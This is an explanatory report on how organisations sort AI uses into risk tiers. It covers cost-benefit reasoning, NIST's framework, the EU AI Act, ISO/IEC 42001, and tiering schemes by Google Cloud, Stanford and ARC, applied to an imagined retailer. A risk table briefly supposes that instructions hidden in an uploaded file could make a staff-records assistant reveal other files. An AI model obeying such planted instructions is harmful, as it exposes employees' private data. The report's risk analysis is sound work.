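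According to Cox, a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. When frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

Different people can also rate the same risk differently. In case A, the chance of harm from one request is far below 1%, the lowest of the five likelihood levels, but at least one harm is almost certain across a million requests, which is the highest level. Both ratings are correct, so the tier may depend on whether the person filling in the form was thinking of one request or a million.

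Even an accurate risk matrix would be a poor guide to spending, because it doesn't include the cost of a check or the share of harms the check stops.

Defenders of risk matrices reply that using numerical probabilities is often worse. Nobody really knows that one chatbot request in 100,000 leads to harm, and people may find it easier to agree on "unlikely but serious" than on an invented probability. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods for companies that aim to build AI with broadly human abilities, strongly recommends matrices, describing them as easy to use and helpful for comparing different kinds of risk.

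In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested Cox's criticism on infections from blood transfusions in Canada. The largest risk in the low category was 1,000 times the smallest, but every observed medium risk was still larger than every low one. They found a low risk that exceeded a medium one only after they generated additional data points. They advise organisations to keep using matrices to start a discussion, but not to decide by the rating alone.

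This seems right for sorting the obvious cases. But categories can hide disagreement, because two people may both choose "unlikely" when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 100,000. Estimating rough ranges for p, L and d before a deployer pays for an expensive check would at least reveal that disagreement.

### When nobody knows the chance of harm

A deployer often needs to know only whether p is above or below the break-even point. In case A, the guard model is worth running whether one request in 1,000 is harmful or one in 500,000, so a very rough estimate of p is enough.

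Showing that a check is unnecessary is much harder. A system that shows no errors in testing may still have a true error rate well above zero. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calculates that it takes about 2,995 error-free cases to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. By the same formula, it would take about 2.2 million harmless requests to show that case A is below its break-even point, which is more than twice the traffic in the example. The cases must also be independent. A thousand invoices from one supplier's template are much weaker evidence than a thousand from different suppliers.

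Ordinary tests can miss harms that will happen in use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that a model that seems safe can produce harmful outputs too rarely for a test to find but often enough to appear once many people use it. The paper offers a more efficient way to estimate how often such outputs occur, but the method, like a probe, needs access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of real use are also less precise for very rare events.

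A deployer who has to guess an AI's error rate usually loses less by guessing too high than too low. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts and needs five minutes on average to find an error. A worker who underestimates the AI's error rate by a factor of ten loses 33.5 minutes per task, including the loss from missed errors, while one who overestimates it by a factor of ten loses about seven minutes. Both figures assume an error rate high enough for some checking to be worthwhile.

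Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer compared drafts with company filings. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when Lijo gave it the true rate. The experiment used a single AI model and doesn't show how people would behave.

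### Ruinous losses, outsiders and rights

The average loss is a poor guide when a single loss could destroy the company. Suppose a retailer worth $100 million faces a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $500 million loss. The average loss is $50,000 a year, so under the rule a $60,000 check would not be worth its cost even if it removed the risk entirely. But one such loss would bankrupt the retailer, so it could not make up the loss over later years. The retailer also can't lose more than it has, so customers and creditors would bear most of the damage.

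*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* uses hard limits for critical errors. A system must stay below a maximum rate for each kind before it may work without human review, however good its average score is. Neither the paper nor the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, sets those limits, so the organisation has to choose them itself. No feasible test could show that a system meets the limit for a very rare disaster, so it may be more practical to reduce the possible loss (L), for example by capping how much the refund agent can pay out in a day.

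The rule can also lead to the wrong decision when someone outside the company suffers the harm. The $5,000 in case B might be what a wrongful rejection costs the candidate. If the company expects to lose only $500 for each one, in legal claims and missed talent, the review costs $150,000 and prevents $25,000 of the company's own losses. A company that counted only those losses would drop the review, even though it is worth its cost to society as a whole.

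Negligence law tries to make organisations count the harm they cause to others. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered whether a barge owner should have kept someone on board. The barge had broken loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sunk while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner is liable if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) times the resulting injury (L). In this formula, B < P × L, the injury includes damage to others. But liability changes a company's calculation only if victims are likely to claim, and a rejected applicant rarely learns that an AI tool made a mistake.

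The rule gives the same result whether the 100 wrongful rejections fall on applicants at random or all on members of one ethnic group. Many people would also object to putting a price on some of these harms at all. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, suggest a way to avoid fixing a price in advance. They calculate how much worse a missed case would have to be than an unnecessary treatment to justify treating the patient, then ask whether it is that much worse. For example, if a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, treatment makes sense only if a missed case is at least four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. In case B, the equivalent question is whether preventing a wrongful rejection is worth at least $3,000.

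Someone who believes that fair treatment can't be valued in money will reject that question too. A company can respect this view by requiring human review of every rejection and using the rule only to choose the cheapest adequate way to do it. It still has to decide how much review is enough. The reviewers in case B miss 50 wrongful rejections. A second round that caught half of those would prevent $125,000 of harm for another $150,000, so a company following the rule would stop after one round. A company that won't put a dollar value on the harm needs some other reason to stop there.

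## What do NIST's framework and the law say about setting risk tiers?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to give riskier AI uses more attention but leaves them to decide what counts as risky. It also sets no rule for how much checking is enough. The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses, though a provider can sometimes conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk.

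### How the framework ranks risks

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and applies to any sector. It recommends the most thorough process for the highest risks and allows less attention for low-risk uses, because resources are scarce. Nobody can prevent every failure, and an organisation that tries may waste effort it needs for the worst ones. The framework defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, much like p × L in the previous section.

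NIST (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies and decides who is responsible. Under Map, it describes a particular system, the people it affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests and monitors the system. Under Manage, it decides which risks to treat and how, given its resources. The functions contain numbered provisions, and five of these matter most for sorting uses into risk tiers.

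In GOVERN 1.3, NIST asks for procedures that set "the needed level of risk management activities" according to the organisation's risk tolerance, meaning its readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. This is the framework's clearest support for tiering, because it implies that some uses need more work than others. In MAP 1.5, NIST asks organisations to determine their risk tolerance and write it down, but it doesn't supply a figure. It refers them to the law and industry guidelines, and tells them to define a "reasonable" tolerance where no guidelines exist. Two retailers with identical refund agents could therefore both follow the framework but check the agents very differently, because one accepts $200 a day in mistaken refunds and the other accepts $5,000.

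Under MAP 5.1, organisations should estimate the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact". The evidence can come from similar systems elsewhere, public incident reports or feedback from people outside the team. This helps with a new refund agent that has no record yet. NIST warns that a risk nobody can measure is not necessarily high or low. Organisations should measure the most significant risks first and record the ones they can't or won't measure.

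MANAGE 1.2 asks organisations to decide which risks to treat first "based on impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". Ranking by the size of the risk alone can waste a budget, as the previous section showed, and the words "resources or methods" let a company also consider whether it has a check that works. But NIST doesn't explain how to weigh resources against impact and likelihood, so a manager could cite the same words to postpone an expensive check on a serious risk.

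In MANAGE 1.4, NIST asks organisations to document residual risk, which it defines as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". For example, if the retailer's checks stop 80% of fraudulent claims, it should record the 20% that will get through. The retailer can add up such losses in dollars, but a company can't calculate a sum if it rates its risks only as low, medium or high.

The documentation under MANAGE 1.4 covers risks to organisations that acquire the system and to its end users. For the applicant ranker, the end user is the recruiter. The applicants, who bear most of the harm, are "affected individuals" in NIST's terms, and MANAGE 1.4 doesn't mention them. NIST acknowledges elsewhere in the framework that residual risk affects them directly.

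An organisation's risk tolerance also determines whether a system may launch. Under MEASURE 2.6, the organisation should show that the system's remaining risk doesn't exceed that tolerance. If the risk is unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, NIST advises stopping development and deployment until the organisation can manage the risk.

NIST offers some guidance for an initial ranking. A system may deserve higher priority if its training data includes sensitive material, such as personal information, or if its outputs affect people directly or indirectly. It may deserve lower priority if it interacts only with other computer systems and its training data isn't sensitive, although NIST cautions that such systems can still end up affecting people.

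By these clues, the staff-records assistant would start with a high priority because its answers affect employees. The clue about data fits less well, because the assistant searches personnel files but may never have been trained on them. A company that adopts this clue should probably also ask which data the system can read.

### The factors for defining tiers

A profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology, such as hiring. A company could also write one profile of how it manages AI now and another of how it wants to, then compare them to find the gaps. NIST doesn't prescribe a template.

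NIST has also written profiles itself. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, suggests actions under the framework's provisions. The first action under GOVERN 1.3, GV-1.3-001, lists nine factors to consider "when updating or defining risk tiers". The table applies them to the staff-records assistant, with invented ratings.

| Factor | Staff-records assistant | Rating |
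|---|---|---|
| Effect on the integrity of information | A manager may repeat a false answer, but the assistant publishes nothing | Low |
| Dependencies on other computer systems | It relies on the personnel database and its access controls | High |
| Harm to fundamental rights or public safety | It could expose an employee's medical details | High |
| Offensive, discriminatory or untruthful output | It could invent a disciplinary warning | Medium |
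| Psychological effects | Managers are unlikely to become attached to a records search | Low |
| Malicious use | A manager could look up a rival's pay | Medium |
| New security vulnerabilities | Instructions hidden in an uploaded file could make it reveal other files | High |
| Different effects on different groups | Employees with long medical records have more to lose from a leak | Medium |
| Unreliable or changing performance | Its answers may change when the supplier updates the model | Medium |

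If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the ratings average 2.1, so a company that uses the average would put the assistant in the middle tier. A company that goes by the highest rating would put it in the top tier. Both would be following the profile, because NIST names the factors but sets no tiers, weights or cut-offs. The factors also overlap. The risk of leaking a single medical file affects at least three of the ratings, so adding them up can count the same risk several times.

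The list doesn't mention privacy, although the same NIST profile includes data privacy among the 12 main risks of generative AI. The retailer can still count a leak of pay or medical details under fundamental rights or security, as the table does. But a company that copied the nine factors into a questionnaire without adding a question about personal data could underrate the assistant's most obvious risk.

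In the next action, GV-1.3-002, NIST suggests setting minimum thresholds for performance and using them in the decision to launch. A system's tier determines how much testing it gets, and the thresholds are used to judge whether the results are good enough. NIST leaves the choice of threshold to the organisation. The retailer might require that the assistant wrongly reveals a file in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. Confirming that would take about 3,000 attempts without a leak, as in the previous section.

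NIST also suggests keeping an up-to-date hierarchy of risks, reconsidering the organisation's risk tolerance when severe harms are occurring, and having a plan to halt a system if its risk turns out to be too great. It recommends independent evaluations whose type and rigour are proportional to the risk. That could support a lighter review for the meeting summariser than for the staff-records assistant, but NIST doesn't specify what either review should involve.

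NIST suggests that organisations define any exemptions from their AI inventory for generative AI embedded in other software. These exemptions could leave some uses without a tier. With an exemption, the retailer would not have to register every spelling assistant. But if the exemption also covers an AI feature that a supplier adds to the recruitment software, nobody may ever assess that feature.

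### What became of NIST's Implementation Tiers

NIST once planned to include "Implementation Tiers" in its framework. Its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) proposed them alongside profiles and a core of functions, a structure modelled on NIST's earlier frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy. The tiers would have helped an organisation judge whether its processes, engineering tools and expert staff were sufficient to manage its risks. A retailer's tier would therefore have depended on how well prepared it was, not on the risk of a particular AI use, such as summarising meetings or ranking applicants.

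In March 2022, NIST left the tiers out of the first full draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* and offered to add them later if people found them helpful. The final version has only the core and the profiles.

The 2022 draft included a passage on thresholds, the values that trigger a response. NIST said that thresholds could be used to set levels of risk such as low, medium and high, but declined to prescribe any thresholds itself. In comments on the draft, a reviewer from the consultancy Avanade gave the example of a company that would start a review if 20 customers in a day gave up on its chatbot and asked for a person. In the final version, NIST replaced the passage with one on risk tolerance.

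### The revision and the newer drafts

NIST is revising the 2023 framework, according to its main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*. One reason, given in a notice above NIST's online *Executive Summary* (2023), is that the White House told NIST on July 23, 2025, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026 the notice still described the new version as in progress, and NIST didn't announce its release when it updated its AI programme page on September 30, so version 1.0 remains the one to use.

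The White House's instruction could affect the factors for defining tiers if NIST applies it to the Generative AI Profile, because the first factor, information integrity, covers misinformation. The instruction doesn't concern risk tolerance or how risks are ranked.

The newer drafts don't rank uses either. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a profile for critical infrastructure that would guide operators towards suitable practices and help them tell suppliers what they need. The note's examples range from fault-diagnosis software to autonomous vehicles, but it doesn't propose tiers for them.

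NIST came closer to a ranking in its draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, published in December 2025. The draft gave one of three priority levels to each cybersecurity outcome (a result that an organisation's security programme should achieve), so it ranked security work rather than uses of AI. Readers found the priorities unclear, and in April 2026 NIST wrote in its *Discussion Essay* (2026) that its preferred option was to remove them. NIST also planned a working session on AI agents for May as part of extending the profile's technical content.

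NIST's reasons for dropping the priorities apply equally well to AI uses. Priorities differ between a hospital and a shop, and work that is urgent today may soon be routine. NIST also worried that a low priority in its profile could make it harder for staff to get money for something their organisation considers critical. NIST thinks priorities can work well in a profile for a single sector, which suggests that an industry body might be better placed than NIST to publish a common set of tiers.

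NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) describes another draft, which would have organisations describe different kinds of technology risk in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them and divide resources among them. That would help a company compare the cost of a refund agent's mistakes with the cost of a data breach. NIST is accepting comments until December 7, 2026.

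### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets fixed legal duties for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, credit and policing. In the United States, federal agencies have their own binding category of high-impact AI, but it doesn't apply to a private retailer's decisions.

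Annex III includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so it covers the applicant ranker. It doesn't cover the refund agent, however much money the agent might lose, because the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that also wants to protect its own money needs to set its own tiers.

The areas in Annex III are broad enough to include some fairly harmless tools. Article 6(3) therefore exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions.

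| Condition in Article 6(3) | Possible example in hiring |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | It separates CVs from cover letters |
| It improves the result of work a person has already completed | It corrects the grammar in a recruiter's finished assessment |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review | It points out that one recruiter's scores were unusually low, and a person looks into why |
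| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | It translates applications for the recruiter |

The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work or their reliability. The applicant ranker does this, so it is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application.

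The staff-records assistant is harder to classify because the same search software could be in either class, depending on its intended purpose. If its supplier intends it only to find documents, it may fall outside Annex III or count as preparatory. If the supplier intends it to identify staff who deserve a promotion, it falls under the employment heading, and the exemption doesn't apply because the assistant evaluates people.

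The provider, not the deployer, decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities on request. The authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

A weakness of the exemption is that providers have a commercial interest in the answer they give, as does a manager who fills in a questionnaire about a tool they want. A possible defence is that approving every translation tool would take time that regulators need for riskier systems. How well the exemption works will depend on how often the authorities check the providers' reasoning.

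A deployer can't always rely on the provider's classification. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the retailer's recruiters start using a general-purpose chatbot to score applicants, the retailer may itself have to meet the requirements for a high-risk system, including technical documentation and a conformity assessment. An employee could make this change without buying new software, so the retailer has good reason to register uses as well as products.

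If the retailer buys a high-risk applicant ranker and uses it as intended, it has the lighter duties of a deployer. It must:

- follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents;
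- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them.

Before using a high-risk system on its existing staff, an employer must also inform them and their representatives. Public bodies and some other deployers must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. These other deployers include companies that use AI to assess people's credit or price their life or health insurance. An ordinary retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants doesn't have to do this assessment.

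These duties don't apply yet. The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them to December 2, 2027. It moved the date for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. In the meantime, the applicant ranker is still subject to the discrimination and data protection laws that apply to hiring.

### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

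A company can also have an outside auditor certify how it manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system (an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI). The organisation must define which risks it will accept, assess their likelihood and consequences, and decide which to address first. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, and its management must approve any risk that remains. Like NIST's framework, the standard leaves the tiers and cut-offs to the organisation. The certificate covers the management system, not each AI product, so a certified retailer could follow its own procedure and still put the applicant ranker in too low a tier.

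## How do organisations turn a use case into a risk tier?

NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 don't set risk tiers, so organisations write their own schemes or adopt someone else's. Published schemes use much the same questions but combine the answers differently, so the same answers can lead to different tiers.

### Three published schemes

In a May 2026 guide, Kaganovich and Chuvakin of Google Cloud's security office propose five steps, starting with rating the system's autonomy. The rating is "critical" if the system can carry out transactions, end contracts or change live software without human sign-off, moderate if a person must approve its output before anything happens, and low if it only drafts or summarises internal text.

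The company then considers how the system works. A simple tool stays within fixed limits, an agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, and a group of agents can behave in ways nobody planned. Next, the company considers what data the system can reach. An attacker who hijacks an agent can reach everything the agent can, so Kaganovich and Chuvakin advise treating the agent like a highly privileged account that may not be trustworthy. Fourth, the company asks who would be harmed if the system failed. Kaganovich and Chuvakin rate systems that deal with customers as higher risk, tools for employees as moderate, and back-office processes as lower.

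The last step is to check that the safeguards work. Kaganovich and Chuvakin would count a safeguard only if software can verify it, and they call a written ban with nothing to enforce it "governance theater". The retailer could therefore count a daily payment limit built into the refund agent's software, but not a memo telling staff to keep refunds small.

Kaganovich and Chuvakin give no rule for combining the steps, so the company has to decide which rating counts when they differ. For example, an agent that changes live software on its own is critical for autonomy but may be lower risk for audience. Kaganovich and Chuvakin call the audience categories illustrative and accept that a back-office process can be high risk. Companies can therefore use their judgement, but two departments could give the same answers and end up in different tiers.

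Stanford University considers the risk tier, the category of agent, and whether the tool comes from a supplier the university has not approved. Its *Know Your Risks* defines the tiers. The low tier covers systems that only search, retrieve or summarise low-risk data for internal use. The moderate tier covers systems that analyse internal business data, inform internal decisions or make limited use of tools within a set workflow. A system is high-risk if, for example, its actions affect sensitive data, it works across major systems without human oversight, or its actions are hard to reverse.

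The page also gives examples for each tier, which don't always match the definitions. A tool that scores CVs and leaves the decision to a recruiter fits the definition of moderate risk, because it informs an internal decision. But the examples of high-risk systems include all "Employment and Human Resources (HR) related functions". The example is probably the better guide here, because it reflects what the tool is for. Someone whose use isn't among the examples has only the definitions to go by.

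An agent's category depends on whether it serves one person, a department or the public. The category affects who is responsible and which controls apply, but low-risk and moderate-risk uses of approved tools can launch on self-certification in all three categories.

The third scheme is ARC, which Liu and colleagues at the Responsible AI Institute published in July 2026. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. For "action authority", for instance, 1 means "read-only or advisory", 2 means that the agent can create or change content, and 3 means that it can carry out transactions in full. The other eleven dimensions are:

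- autonomy, the breadth of its decisions, and how far one action sets off others;
- how many systems it can reach, and how many people a failure would affect;
- memory, the reversibility of its actions, and its control over other agents;
- the sensitivity of its data, what someone could infer by combining that data, and the routes by which data can leave.

The assessor also picks one of five autonomy levels, from an agent that acts only on a user's command to one that the user can merely watch.

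### How ARC combines its scores

ARC turns these answers into a tier as follows:

- **Low:** every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- **Medium:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- **High:** any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at the top autonomy level.

The average never changes the tier. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out the low tier. The highest score alone separates low from medium under Liu and colleagues' rule, although they keep the average because they believe it helps.

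The autonomy level seldom changes an agent's ARC tier either. An agent at the top level works without human approval, so it should already score 3 for autonomy. Levels three and four can lift a borderline agent to medium, but an agent that leads the work and only consults its user would normally already score at least 2 for autonomy. An agent's ARC tier is therefore almost always its highest score on the twelve dimensions.

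Liu and colleagues illustrate the scheme with seven types of agent. The scores describe imagined typical deployments, not systems that anyone tested.

| Type of agent | Average score | Highest score | ARC tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 2.33 | 3 | High |
| Tool-using agent | 2.08 | 3 | High |
| Physical agent, such as a self-driving car | 1.92 | 3 | High |
| Decision support system | 1.42 | 3 | High |
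| Transaction agent | 1.25 | 2 | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 1.17 | 2 | Medium |
| Coding assistant (autocomplete only) | 1.17 | 2 | Medium |

The decision support system shows why someone might prefer the highest score to the average. It only gives advice, so it scores 1 on most dimensions, but it may use regulated medical or financial data. With a cut-off of 1.5, the average alone would put it in the low tier.

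An average also can't distinguish one serious risk from two moderate ones. An agent with one 3 and eleven 1s averages 1.17, the same as the knowledge assistant, which has two 2s and ten 1s. The University of California's *UC AI Council Risk Assessment Guide* warns against relying on a total score for this reason. It also advises users to treat unknowns as risks, including anything a supplier won't disclose.

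California's state bodies also use the highest of several ratings as the overall risk level. Under the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), they rate the system, its data and the business process it serves. Only systems rated moderate or high need the second part of the assessment. The department can audit low ratings that look doubtful, which gives staff a reason not to choose low just to avoid the extra work.

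Using the highest score has a different weakness, which is that schemes with more questions tend to produce higher tiers. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of scoring 1 on each question and the answers are independent. Its chance of scoring 1 on every question is 51% with three questions, but only 7% with twelve. Real answers are related, so the effect would be smaller, but an extra question can never lower the tier. With an average, extra questions about harmless features can hide a serious risk. Under either method, the designer of a questionnaire can change the tiers by changing the questions, even if the systems stay the same.

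Using the highest score also means that one answer can decide the tier. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as systems that execute purchases, payments and claims, yet they give their example agent a 1 for action authority, the score for an agent that is "read-only or advisory". A score of 3, for "Full transaction execution authority", seems to fit much better. It would move the agent from the medium tier to the high tier, although the agent's average score would rise only from 1.25 to 1.42. The agent also scores 1 for reversibility, meaning that someone can fully undo its actions, but a payment to a fraudster often can't be fully undone.

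Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people may interpret the dimensions differently, and they wrote detailed descriptions to reduce the problem. But if they can still score a payment agent as advisory, a manager in a hurry could easily do the same.

### What a strict scheme saves

In ARC's illustration, four of the seven agents are high-risk and none are low-risk. Even the autocomplete tool is medium-risk, although ARC expects such tools to be low-risk in its separate guide to coding assistants. The tool scores 2 for data sensitivity because it may see confidential code, and 2 for memory because it remembers the current session. Any agent that can see internal documents is also at least medium-risk because of data sensitivity, so few office tools can be low-risk.

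Triage saves little time if very few uses get a light review. Suppose a company has 100 uses of AI, and a review takes 4 hours in the low tier, 15 in the medium tier and 40 in the high tier.

| How the 100 uses are classified | Hours of review | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| All high | 4,000 | None |
| 57 high and 43 medium, as in ARC's illustration | 2,925 | 27% |
| 10 high, 30 medium and 60 low | 1,090 | 73% |

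The hours are invented, and ARC's seven types aren't a representative sample of the AI that companies use. But the comparison shows how much the saving depends on keeping uses out of the top tier.

When the top tier is crowded, reviewers also can't tell from the tier alone which use to check first. In ARC's illustration, the autonomous agent and the decision support system are both high-risk, although one scores high on four dimensions and the other on only one. A company with forty high-risk uses would still have to rank them. The average that ARC calculates but doesn't need could be a rough first guide, as long as the company also looks at the individual scores.

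Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk features should offset a high-risk one. They consider the objection that this is too strict, giving the example of Britain's National Health Service, which adopted voice technology despite its high-risk features and, in their view, became much more efficient as a result. They reply that an early warning gives developers time to add safeguards, and that products which follow strict rules now are more likely to survive when such rules become law.

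The first point is a good argument against averaging, but a weaker one for applying every top-tier check, which in ARC can include approval by the company's board. If an agent scores 3 only because it can read medical records, strict limits on access will probably do more good than board approval.

An organisation can address a single serious risk without moving the whole use into the top tier. Lehigh University gives each use an overall score in one of five bands, and adds recommendations when any one dimension is high. ARC has a checklist of additional factors, including personal data and credit decisions, that affect the recommended safeguards but not the tier.

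### The retailer's five uses in each scheme

The next table applies the three schemes to the online retailer's five uses. It depends on several assumptions:

- In the Google Cloud scheme, which has no rule for combining ratings, the tier is the higher of the ratings for autonomy and audience.
- In Stanford's scheme, the retailer's internal data counts as the university's own administrative data would, so all five uses are in scope. All the tools come from approved suppliers.
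- In ARC, medical details, pay and job applications count as regulated data. The refund agent scores 3 for action authority.
- The summariser handles only routine meetings, and recruiters make the final decision on applicants.

| Use case | Google Cloud | Stanford | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summariser | Moderate: it only summarises, but employees rely on it | Low: it only summarises internal information | Medium: it processes internal data |
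| Code-completion tool | Moderate: a programmer accepts each suggestion | Low or moderate: this depends on how sensitive the code is | Medium: it sees confidential code |
| Staff-records assistant | Moderate: employees use it | High: it serves an HR function | High: it reads regulated data |
| Applicant ranker | Moderate: a recruiter makes the decision | High: it serves an HR function | High: it reads regulated data |
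| Refund agent | Critical: it pays without approval | High: its payments are hard to reverse | High: it carries out transactions |

All three schemes put the refund agent in the top tier, but only if the assessor describes it accurately. It would be rated medium if the assessor gave it the same scores as ARC's illustrative transaction agent. Stanford lists "customer service chatbots" as an example of a moderate system, so someone who stopped at that example could certify an agent that pays out money and launch it the same day.

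The applicant ranker is moderate in the Google Cloud scheme but high-risk in the other two. Kaganovich and Chuvakin list "automated HR screening tools" among employee-facing systems, which they rate as moderate because most of the harm stays inside the company. Recruiters operate the ranker, but its mistakes mainly harm applicants, who are outside the company. A retailer could therefore justify a higher rating by taking the question "who is impacted?" literally.

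The ranker's autonomy also depends on how recruiters use it. If they read every application, its ranking is only advice. But if they read only the top 50 of 450, the ranker in effect rejects the other 400 applicants without human approval, which fits the description of a critical system. If recruiters stop reading every application during a busy week, the ranker's rating could therefore change from moderate to critical with no change to the software.

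ARC rates the ranker high because job applications contain regulated data. None of ARC's twelve dimensions measures how much a decision matters to the person it concerns. If the retailer scored the data as merely confidential and assumed that the harm stayed within one department, the rating could drop to medium even though the ranker still rejected the same people.

The staff-records assistant is only moderate in the Google Cloud column because Kaganovich and Chuvakin don't attach low, moderate and high ratings to data access. A careful company following their advice to treat an agent as a privileged account would rate the assistant higher. The meeting summariser would probably become high-risk under both Stanford's scheme and ARC if the HR department used it to record a meeting about someone's sick leave, so the retailer may need two entries in its inventory for the same software.

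### What each tier triggers

The tier determines which requirements and safeguards apply. In Stanford's scheme, each tier adds to the requirements of the one below. ARC matches each tier with its own types of safeguard, and Kaganovich and Chuvakin recommend a different set of safeguards for each level of autonomy.

| Tier | Google Cloud | Stanford | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Normal data-handling rules and a reminder to check the output | A checklist, and an owner who watches for changes | Documentation, logs and basic human oversight |
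| Moderate or medium | Human approval, with cited sources and a confidence threshold to help the reviewer | Regular monitoring, accuracy tests and a way to reach a person | Limits on behaviour, closer monitoring and a way to shut the agent off |
| High or critical | Defined decision rules, automatic real-time guardrails and an emergency stop | Human oversight, a Data Risk Assessment and annual review | Outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators |

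In the Google Cloud scheme, people approve outputs in the middle tier and software does most of the checking in the top one. This follows from the definitions, because a system that needs approval for every action isn't autonomous. The retailer could move the refund agent out of the critical tier for autonomy by having a clerk approve each payment. At the $1 per approval estimated earlier, approving 500 refunds a day would cost $500 a day.

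Stanford's general advice would lead to much the same arrangement. Stanford recommends human approval for spending, deletions, messages to outsiders, changes to permissions and updates to official records, and doesn't limit this to high-risk systems. A rule about particular actions is easier to apply than a tier, because the software can stop at the payment step regardless of the questionnaire result. The agent can still read complaints and look up orders without interruption.

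### How Microsoft and two banks choose uses for review

Microsoft reviews what it calls Sensitive Uses of AI. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a product or project needs this review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any one of three things:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, for example by deciding who gets healthcare first;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
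- restrict someone's human rights.

These criteria concern effects on people, which ARC's dimensions mostly leave out. The applicant ranker would clearly qualify because a job is a life opportunity, while the meeting summariser normally wouldn't. The refund agent is a less certain case, because losing a refund rarely changes someone's life. But Microsoft also gives autonomy some weight in practice. It reviewed Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings, because of its ability to act.

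The team received more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly a quarter of the more than 1,900 it has handled since 2019. Over 30% of the year's cases involved agents, computer control, or other autonomy in office work. Nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences.

Microsoft also handled nearly 2,500 cases that year in its more general reviews of generative AI products and features. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software selects the requirements that apply. Factual questions should leave less room for interpretation than ARC's descriptions. For example, two people are more likely to agree on whether an agent can issue a payment than on whether its decisions are "localised". Microsoft has also added quality checks, so it evidently doesn't rely on the answers alone.

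The case counts measure how much reviewing Microsoft does, but not how often a review improves or stops a product. The company's account of Copilot Cowork gives some idea of the results. The agent must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions allowed it. It refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June.

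Microsoft has recently added rules for its own use of other companies' AI applications. The team that wants an application first checks whether the use is Restricted, which means it can't go ahead, or Sensitive, which means it needs a review. The team also records any residual risk and its reasons for proceeding. Microsoft varies the safeguards within a single tool for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary. Engineers who work on more sensitive code face extra restrictions, such as limits on which AI models they can use. The retailer could similarly allow its code-completion tool everywhere except in the software that takes payments.

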